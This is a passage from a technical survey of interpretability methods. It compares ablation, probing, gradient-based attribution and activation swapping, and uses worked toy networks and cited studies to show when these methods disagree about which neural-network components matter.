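Varying other factors adds equations, sometimes enough to determine the weights. If the analyst knows that the output is linear in the neurons of the matching-digits network, regressing the "different" logit on h₁ and h₂ recovers both weights, which are 2, because the two neurons vary separately. But suppose that two components both equal s on every input, and that y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ also equals s. Then we can conclude only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights could be 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 5 and −4, and no further input can distinguish these cases. Holding h₁ at 0 while h₂ keeps its value does distinguish them, because y falls by s, s/2 or 5s respectively.

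With weights 1 and 0, the second component follows s perfectly but has no effect on the output. Conversely, the "different" logit depends on both neurons but stayed the same in the earlier change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because h₁ contributed −2 and h₂ contributed +2.

An analyst who has the weights can calculate the missing effects as gradients. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, turned the chain rule into a score called conductance. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and add up each unit's term along the way:

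conductance of hⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dt) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores for a layer add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs. A unit scores zero if it doesn't respond to the input, or if the output doesn't respond to it. The choice of baseline is still somewhat arbitrary, much like the choice of replacement value in an ablation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with ablation damage in an image-recognition network, using the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 images. A filter is one set of weights applied across the whole image. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for raw activation, so among the most active filters, how strongly a filter responded was almost unrelated to how much the prediction depended on it. Activation times gradient reached 0.92, but they warn that ablating filters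 one at a time favours that score.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe the same two factors in terms borrowed from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activations reflect only the receptive field. In ResNet-50, another image network, the researchers needed to ablate fewer channels to stop the network from recognizing a class when they chose the channels by contribution rather than by activation.

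### Selectivity and ablation damage

If a neuron responds to only one kind of input, it is natural to assume that the network relies on it to recognise that kind. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), on ten classes of small pictures (CIFAR-10) and on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

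(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in the network's error.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted the damage from ablating it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they used mutual information instead of selectivity.

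This is partly due to how damage is measured. A ReLU unit with selectivity 1 already outputs zero for every class but its own, so setting it to zero can affect at most one image in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand on ImageNet. Averaging the damage over all images will make such a unit look unimportant even if its own class depends on it completely.

Later studies found some support for this explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, review a study by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always the preferred one. Gains on other classes often hid this loss in the overall score. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but when they removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Redundancy could explain the difference,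 because removing one of several units that carry the same information does little harm.

To avoid this problem, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. On CIFAR-10 they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. On another data set, accuracy rose by more than 2%. These networks evidently didn't need selective units. But a network that has selective units may still use them, since the networks trained under the penalty may have learned a different method.

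In an experiment on GPT-2 in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), selectivity did predict where ablation would do damage. The experiment tested features that each respond when a particular name is the indirect object. Ablating one lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where the name it responds to was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Ablating the five most selective features together only reduced accuracy over the whole test set from 100% to 98.4%.

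### Decodable variables that the network may not use

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Linear probes classified whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy. Yet zeroing the activation along a probe's direction had a small effect, comparable to removing a random direction, whereas ablating the whole high-level state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by about 19 percentage points.

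So the network depends on the state, but apparently not on the directions that the probes found. The state has 512 dimensions, however, and other directions may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports similar redundancy among the units of a language model. Ablating a single readable unit had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, because training had spread the same feature over many units. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable.

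Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them separately by alignment with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer of "True" or "False" was to them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 features, against about 2 expected by chance. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

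However, alignment ignores how active a feature is, and a feature that is nearly always inactive contributes little to the probe or anything else. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account in selecting features, the selected features flipped 17.6% of answers. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from judging importance by the probe's weights alone.

Huang and Chang found that a probe's accuracy didn't always match the effect of swapping activations. In the last layers of their counting network, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in that patch's activation from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers the probe did poorly, yet the swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. The patch may still have carried information about the count that the probe missed. The probe was linear and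 had to name an exact number from 1 to 10, and with more shapes the swaps often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it.

A variable can also be present in many layers even when intervening on it has much effect in only a few. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a direction in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B that was highly informative across roughly the first sixteen layers, but the effect of intervening on it had by far its clearest peak at layer 5. Probing narrowed the search but couldn't identify layer 5 on its own.

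Probes and ablation sometimes identify the same neurons as important. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes networks that estimate the effect of a treatment while adjusting for a background variable. Ablating the neurons that a probe for that variable weighted most heavily changed the estimate most.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

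Activations can be atypical even when the network computes them itself. An input with a single non-zero value may look nothing like the training data, in which case the network's response is real but may have little to do with how it performs its task.

Researchers who study feature importance, meaning how much each part of an input matters to a prediction, have dealt with this problem for years. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a minimal example. If x₃ = x₁x₂ throughout the data, changing x₃ alone produces an input that never appears in the data. The paper also describes models designed to exploit this weakness, which discriminated on a protected characteristic on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a popular explanation method generates, so the explanations made them look fair.

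Blanking part of an input requires choosing a replacement value, just as ablation does. Li and Janson note that many of the usual replacements were first used on inputs. Suppose we remove x₂ from the input (1, 0) in the matching-digits network. Replacing it with 0 changes nothing, replacing it with 1 flips the answer, and replacing it with its mean, ½, ties the logits at 1. So x₂ can look irrelevant or decisive depending on the replacement.

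Zero is a poor sign of absence here because it is also a real digit. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) recommends a value that never occurs in the data, or an extra input that marks what is missing. But a model has to learn what such a signal means. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a classifier trained on single words and then tested with each word replaced by a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the classifier's prediction for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Every importance score is then a comparison with that arbitrary prediction.

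A more common complaint is that we can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this complaint is misplaced, since for a given trained model the replacement clearly caused the fall. They object instead that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

They removed the same randomly chosen words from test sentences in five ways to measure how much the choice of replacement matters. In one comparison, replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with a placeholder. They then trained models on blanked copies of the examples alongside the originals. This almost eliminated the differences between the replacements and lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. But retraining produces a new model, so,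 as Li and Janson point out, it can't explain the behaviour of an already trained one.

Another remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the rest of the input. This keeps the input realistic, but it can completely hide the model's dependence on a variable. If x₃ always equals x₁x₂, the only plausible replacement for x₃ is the value it already has, so replacing it would never change the output, even if the model used only x₃.

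## A five-unit network on which the two methods disagree

One can work out every score by hand for the following network, in which ablation and input variation give nearly opposite rankings. Its inputs, s and t, are each −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. Its task is to output the sign of s, so t is irrelevant. It has five hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(4) = 4, whatever the input
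- h₂ = h₃ = ReLU(2 + t)
- h₄ = h₅ = ReLU(2 + s)
- z = −h₁ + 3h₂ − 3h₃ + h₄ + h₅

The sums 2 + t and 2 + s are always 1 or 3, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The t terms from h₂ and h₃ cancel, which leaves z = −4 + 2(2 + s) = 2s, and the network is right on all four inputs. Units h₄ and h₅ carry s to the output along with a constant 4, which h₁ subtracts.

### Scores from ablation and from the inputs

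Every unit enters the output linearly, so the earlier formulas for the mean squared change in z apply. Units h₂ to h₅ each have mean 2 and variance 1. For pairs of units, the resampling score also depends on whether both replacements come from the same donor input.

| Units overwritten | Zero | Mean | Resample | Correct answers after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
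| h₂ or h₃ | 45 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| h₄ or h₅ | 5 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| h₂ and h₃ | 0 | 0 | 18 (two donors), 0 (one donor) | 100% |
| h₄ and h₅ | 20 | 4 | 6 (two donors), 8 (one donor) | no answer, z = 0 |

Under all three ablations, h₂ and h₃ each score nine times as high as h₄ or h₅. An analyst who ablated one unit at a time and kept the two highest-scoring units would be left with a pair that contributes nothing to the answer. Optimal ablation wouldn't help, because the best constant under squared error is the mean.

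The accuracies look just as odd. Mean-ablating h₂ gives z = 2s − 3t, which has the wrong sign whenever s and t are equal. Mean-ablating h₄ gives z = s, which always has the right sign.

The other method leaves the network unchanged and varies its inputs. Flipping s changes h₄ and h₅ by 2 each, changes z by 4, and reverses the answer every time. Flipping t changes h₂ and h₃ by 2 each but doesn't change z. Unit h₁ never changes. Across the four inputs, z has a correlation of 1 with h₄ and 0 with h₂, so only h₄ and h₅ look like candidates for carrying the answer.

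That is the right pair, but because h₄ and h₅ are always equal, the recorded values can't show how much each contributes to the output, or whether h₂ and h₃ are connected to it.

### The constant offset

Unit h₁ has the same role as h₃ does in the matching-digits network. Without it, the output would be 2s + 4, which is positive on every input, so anyone pruning the network has to keep h₁ or replace it with a constant. Its zero-ablation score of 16 reflects this, while its mean-ablation score of 0 is the right one for tracing s.

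Offsets also inflate the scores of units that do vary. Under zero ablation, the mean accounts for 36 of h₂'s 45 points and 4 of h₄'s 5. Normally h₄ is 3 when s is +1 and 1 when s is −1, so setting it to 0 pushes it past its usual value for a negative answer. This gives z = s − 2, which is negative for both values of s. The network then always answers "negative", and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the network doesn't need the information h₄ carries about s to answer correctly.

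Language models contain much larger offsets. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were far larger than the other 40,000 or so. The largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation was around 0.2. Setting these few activations to zero lowered the model's average score on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

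Zeroing a large constant may do little damage. In the linear formula, the damage is the squared weight times the squared mean, so a small weight can offset a large mean. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on one set of texts from 9.07 to 6,249, while replacing them with their averages left it at 9.07. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, zeroing raised it only from 6.08 to 6.23. They found no clear way to predict which models depend on these activations.

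### The cancelling pair

No constant does better than the mean as a replacement for h₂ or h₃, so by Li and Janson's standard none of the 9 points from mean ablation is excess. The units' high scores are therefore not an artefact of the replacement value. The network needs h₂'s information about t to undo what h₃ adds.

The ablation score correctly predicts what happens if h₂ alone breaks, which matters to anyone who plans to prune or edit it. The score doesn't show that the answer depends on t, and flipping t tests this directly. But flipping t would also leave the answer unchanged if neither unit were connected to the output, so an analyst who relied on that test alone wouldn't learn that editing h₂ is risky.

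Ablating both units together shows that the pair is removable, provided that the replacements match. With zeros, means or values from a single donor, z stays at 2s. With values from two donors, the replacements differ half the time and the score is 18, the same as for resampling h₂ alone. A program that resampled every component independently would therefore never show that the pair is removable.

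Some cancelling units are necessary, however. Suppose another network has units g₁ = ReLU(3 + s + t) and g₂ = ReLU(2 + t), and its output is g₁ − g₂ − 1, which equals s. As before, flipping t doesn't change the output, and ablating g₂ alone damages it. But here g₂ cancels the t in g₁, the only unit that carries s, so mean-ablating both units leaves the output at 0.

Statisticians call an input that plays this role a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but helps a model subtract noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear model with two inputs and a target of −1 or +1. It derives measures including permutation importance, the rise in error when an analyst shuffles one input across the examples. Shuffling breaks the correlation between the two inputs. The model needs that correlation to subtract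 the noise, so the error rises even when the shuffled input alone carries no information about the target.

Trained networks have a lot of cancellation. *Through the Looking Glass* added up the contributions to the predicted word's logit in 18 language models and found that the total against the word was a median of seven times the net amount in its favour. (In the five-unit network this ratio runs from 2.5 to 6.5, depending on the input.) So the number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on how one counts. The paper needed thousands of components to account for most of the total when it ignored signs, but only dozens to account for most of the net. The opposing contributions needn't come in matched pairs like h₂ and h₃. The paper attributes most of them to the model moving and organising information between layers, and some of that work may be essential.

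### The shared signal

Only units h₄ and h₅ help the network answer correctly, yet they get the lowest scores of any units that vary. Mean-ablating one of them halves z but leaves every answer correct. This result fairly describes how well the network performs without h₄, but it greatly understates how much the network relies on s. Flipping s is a better test of that reliance.

The same formula explains both pairs. When an analyst mean-ablates a set of units with output weights wᵢ, the mean squared change in z is

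Σᵢ wᵢ² Var hᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ).

The first sum contains the scores of the individual units and the second contains a term for each pair. The covariance is 1 between h₂ and h₃ and also between h₄ and h₅. The total is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0 for h₂ and h₃, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for h₄ and h₅. Ablating units one at a time leaves out the pair terms, so it overstates the combined effect of units that cancel each other and understates the combined effect of units that reinforce each other.

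Resampling h₄ and h₅ from one donor gives a mean squared change of 8, the same as replacing s with a random draw. Resampling h₂ and h₃ from one donor gives 0, the same as replacing t. Ablation and input variation therefore agree here when the analyst overwrites every unit that carries a given variable and takes all the replacements from the same input. This is difficult in a large network because nobody has the full list of units that carry a variable.

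Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found what looks like the same kind of redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Some of that gap arises because Ye compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component, not with the sum of the individual drops. Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, and all-or-nothing scores can make damage appear suddenly. In the five-unit network, for example, mean-ablating h₄ and then h₅ subtracts s from the output each time, but accuracy doesn't change until the second ablation.

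### When the rankings must agree

These disagreements cannot arise if the output is z = c + Σ wᵢaᵢ, where the components aᵢ are independent and each averages zero over the input distribution. Zero, mean and resample ablation then rank the components in the same order, as does varying only the inputs and measuring how much of the output's variance each component explains.

The proof takes a few lines. Since every mean is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same thing, and both give wᵢ² Var aᵢ. Resampling gives twice that. For input variation, the share of the variance of z that a straight line in aᵢ explains is Cov(z, aᵢ)² / (Var z · Var aᵢ). Independence makes Cov(z, aᵢ) equal to wᵢ Var aᵢ, so the share is wᵢ² Var aᵢ / Var z. All four scores are thus the same quantity multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on i. The pair terms are zero as well, so the ablation score of any set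 of components is the sum of their individual scores. ∎

The proof requires only that the components be uncorrelated. Its resampling part has a precedent in statistics. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) proves that in an additive model with independent noise, a variable's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term, and then examines how correlation between variables affects this importance.

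The five-unit network has a linear output but breaks both of the other conditions, because its units have non-zero means and each pair is perfectly correlated. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its mean can't be zero unless the neuron is always off. Activations along a direction and the outputs of attention heads can average zero without always being zero, since they can take negative values.

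Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) provide a check on the zero-mean condition in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in each of seven language models, they ablated the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and measured how much accuracy fell. In five models with average activations very close to zero, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. This agreement is almost guaranteed, since both ablations set each unit to nearly the same value. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

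The choice of value also affected how much the selected units appeared to differ from random ones. Zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, four and a half times the 1.68-point drop for random units. Under mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones.

Linearity is probably the hardest condition to meet. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) test for it by swapping activations in both directions. They put a component's activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and its activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. If everything downstream is linear, the two swaps measure the same effect. Any difference between them, which the paper calls the interaction, shows how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network's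 activations.

The interaction was essentially zero throughout 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs. In trained models, it depended on how similar the two prompts were. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of swapping ranked attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). The correlation was 0.10 on the year-completion task in GPT-2 XL, where the prompts differed more. Good agreement on compiled networks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on trained ones.

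### Compensation after ablation

In the five-unit network, removing h₄ does not change h₅. In deeper networks, removing a component may change later components that take its output as input.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer with the fall in that logit after they resampled the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these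 responses restored about 70% of the loss. They occurred even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of such compensation.

After an ablation, the output can partly recover because a component that was lowering it now lowers it less, without any other component switching on. Suppose an early component has activation a = s, a later one reads it and produces b = −a, and the output is 2a + b = s. Setting a to 0 removes its direct contribution of 2s, but it also removes b's contribution of −s, so the output changes by only s. The network seems to have repaired half the damage, but b still computes −a.

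Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair works like this. They asked four open language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then held those neurons at graded values. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite kind of statement and 0 is the midpoint. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line,

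E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so these components oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it fades. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead show a flat stretch and then a rise. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, typically to within 9% of each component's range.

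On this scale, zero, mean and resample ablation differ only in the value of λ, which depends on the data. For example, zeroing h₄ in the five-unit network corresponds to λ = −2 when s is +1 and λ = +2 when s is −1. The evidence covers only one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may differ among other components.

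Some components contribute more once others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output in the indirect-object task. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When the researchers instead held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra contribution had partly offset the loss of the removed heads.

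Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact network can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Both can have the same activation and gradient and no effect when ablated, and differ only once the main component is removed. Varying the inputs won't distinguish them either, unless some input disables the main component. They therefore rank components by how much their ablation effect grows after the main ones are removed. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact network.

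But the name "backup" may cover two kinds of head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the four backup heads most similar to the main name-copying heads. Three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, which makes them more like h₅ than like a reserve. The fourth head's effect grew by about 0.10 when the main heads were removed, and the effect of another, less similar backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The same experiments show that a component's importance can depend heavily on what else is running. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed.

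Compensation also occurs when nobody overwrites an activation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M in which researchers stored the weights of selected attention heads at very low precision with a deliberately poor method. The heads stayed active but worked badly. With ten heads degraded, their direct contribution to the correct answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

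## Activation states that no input produces

Mean-ablating h₂ in the five-unit network sets h₂ to 2 while h₃ is still 1 or 3. No input produces this combination, because the two units are equal on every input. A reachable state is a joint pattern of activations that some input in the stated distribution produces. The five-unit network has four reachable states, one for each input.

Resampling h₂ can also produce a state that no input produces, even though it uses a more ordinary replacement value. It sets h₂ to 1 or 3, and h₂ takes each of these values on half of all inputs. If the drawn value matches the current one, nothing changes. Otherwise h₂ and h₃ differ, which happens on no input.

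### Mixing activations from two inputs

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc to illustrate the problem. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If we take the first neuron's activation from the first input and the second neuron's from the second, we get (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc, even though each neuron's value is one that some input produces.

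They also prove that such swaps can never lead out of a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its neurons take separately. To see why, suppose that no swap leads out of the set, and pick for each neuron any value that it takes somewhere in the set. Start from a state where the first neuron has its chosen value. Swap in the second neuron's chosen value from a state that has it, then the third's, and so on. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains the combination we picked. ∎

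Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes pass this test. The five-unit network fails it because four of its units take two values each, but only 4 of the 16 combinations occur.

Overwriting activations can still produce a state that some input also produces. Replacing a whole layer with its activations on another input always does this for that layer, and so does replacing h₄ and h₅ together with their values on another input. But most ablations overwrite fewer activations than that.

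Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of altering activations on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third swaps activations along trained directions. All three methods produced activations that were further from a sample of natural activations than a second natural sample was. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

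Li and Janson argue that it often makes no sense to single out some interventions as "out of distribution". One can usually predict a neuron's activation almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any overwriting produces a combination of activations with almost no probability of occurring. The label therefore can't separate good interventions from bad ones. Li and Janson instead ask whether the new value causes spoofing. Spoofing can happen even in a reachable state, and it doesn't happen in an unreachable one if later layers treat the new value just like the old one.

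### A unit that fires only under ablation

Add one unit to the five-unit network:

- g = ReLU(1 − |h₄ − 2|)
- z = −h₁ + 3h₂ − 3h₃ + h₄ + h₅ + 5g

The new unit, g, goes in a second layer because computing the absolute value takes two ReLUs: |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). On every input h₄ is 1 or 3, so |h₄ − 2| is 1 and g is 0. The output is still 2s, and the network gets every answer right. g appears to do nothing, no matter how the analyst varies the inputs.

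Now ablate h₄ in each of the four ways.

| Ablation | Value of h₄ | g | z | Correct answers | Mean squared change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | s − 2 | 50% | 5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | s + 5 | 50% | 26 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 0 | 2s or 0 | 50%, otherwise no answer | 2 |
| Optimal | 7/6 | 1/6 | s | 100% | 1 |

Before we added g, mean-ablating h₄ left every answer correct and changed z by a mean square of only 1. With g added, the same ablation makes the network answer "positive" every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The mean was the best constant to substitute in the original network, but here it does more damage than zero, which leaves g inactive.

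The optimal constant, 7/6, brings the score back to 1. It sets h₄ below its average by 5/6, and g fires just enough to add 5/6 to the output. Optimal ablation therefore relies on a unit that the intact network never uses, which is the risk that Li and Janson concede for circuits. It may also miss 7/6, because gradient descent that starts from the mean can move upwards instead and stop at 3, where the score is 2.

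A hidden pathway is a part of the network, like g, that is inactive on all natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention. Whether a pathway is hidden depends on the input distribution. If s could also be 0, h₄ would be 2 on some inputs, g would be active without any ablation, and an analyst who varied the inputs would find it.

### The expected answer by an unexpected route

An analyst would at least notice the damage from g. A hidden pathway is harder to spot when it produces the answer that the analyst predicted. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which this happens. Four activations, a₁ to a₄, feed three units:

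- u₁ = ReLU(0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The circuit answers "A" if the three units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activation patterns. To test whether the difference between the classes' average activations encodes the class, an analyst adds that difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B pattern.

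| Pattern | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers flip to "A", so the test seems to succeed in both cases. The first flip depends entirely on u₃, which is inactive on all four natural patterns, while the second goes through u₁, which the circuit also uses on natural inputs.

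Grant and colleagues then move each altered pattern to the nearest point between the two class-A patterns. Both flips disappear, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. This conclusion seems too strong, because both altered patterns end up at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A patterns, which no input produces. All three units are 0 there, and the circuit doesn't classify this average as "A", so the check would undo a flip by any route, including the one through u₁.

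The active u₃ can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a context value v can push the answer to a third class, "C", if it exceeds a threshold. On natural patterns, that threshold is at least 1.25. After the change to the first class-B pattern, it is only 0.75. An analyst who tested only contexts with a low v would miss this effect.

An unreachable state can produce the expected answer even without a silent unit. Grant and colleagues give the example of an output y = k₁ − k₂ + ½k₃ + ½k₄, where k₁ and k₂ are equal on every input and cancel, like h₂ and h₃ in the five-unit network. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only k₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which no input produces, and y = −1. This matches the second input's answer, as it would if k₂ determined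 the answer, though on natural inputs k₃ and k₄ determine it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in trained networks.

### When leaving the reachable states matters

Some departures from reachable states can't affect the output. If a layer's activations h reach the next step only through a weight matrix W, then adding any vector v in the null space of W (Wv = 0) has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. In the original five-unit network, setting both h₂ and h₃ to 0 gives an unreachable state, but the change lies in the null space of the output weights, so z stays at 2s. If later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing its size without changing its sign also has no effect on the output.

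Whether it is a problem to use activation states that no input produces depends on the claim the analyst wants to support. Zeroing h₂ and h₃ together is a fair test of whether the answer needs the pair, but not of whether either unit affects the output. Some tests even require states that no input produces. To check that the network ignores a direction, for example, the analyst has to push activations along it, including to values they never take.

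The same applies to g. The network fails if we fix h₄ at 2, which is useful to know for anyone who plans to edit the network. But the network doesn't need h₄ to vary in order to answer correctly, since holding h₄ at 7/6 leaves every answer correct. Someone who only wants to steer a model towards some behaviour may not care whether the model normally uses the route that produces it.

Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful to a given claim. They did find a way to train the directions used for swaps so that the altered activations stay closer to natural ones. In a small synthetic test, this training cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They stress that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

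### The dispute over swaps along a direction

Researchers disagree about how to describe such cases when the overwritten component is a direction. Swapping the activation of a direction v means adding (p′ − p)v to the current input's hidden state, where p and p′ are the projections of the current and donor states onto v. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to v stays the same.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows what can go wrong, using a network with one input x, three hidden units and no ReLU. The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

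Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units and leaves out the third. Swapping along v from an input x′ gives the hidden state

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The output is what it would be if v carried the input, yet v includes none of the unit that does. The first unit supplies a difference between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second unit, which normally never changes.

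Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, so that swapping activations along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched in one MLP layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The first three rows of the table give the fall in the correct name's lead as a percentage of the original lead. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

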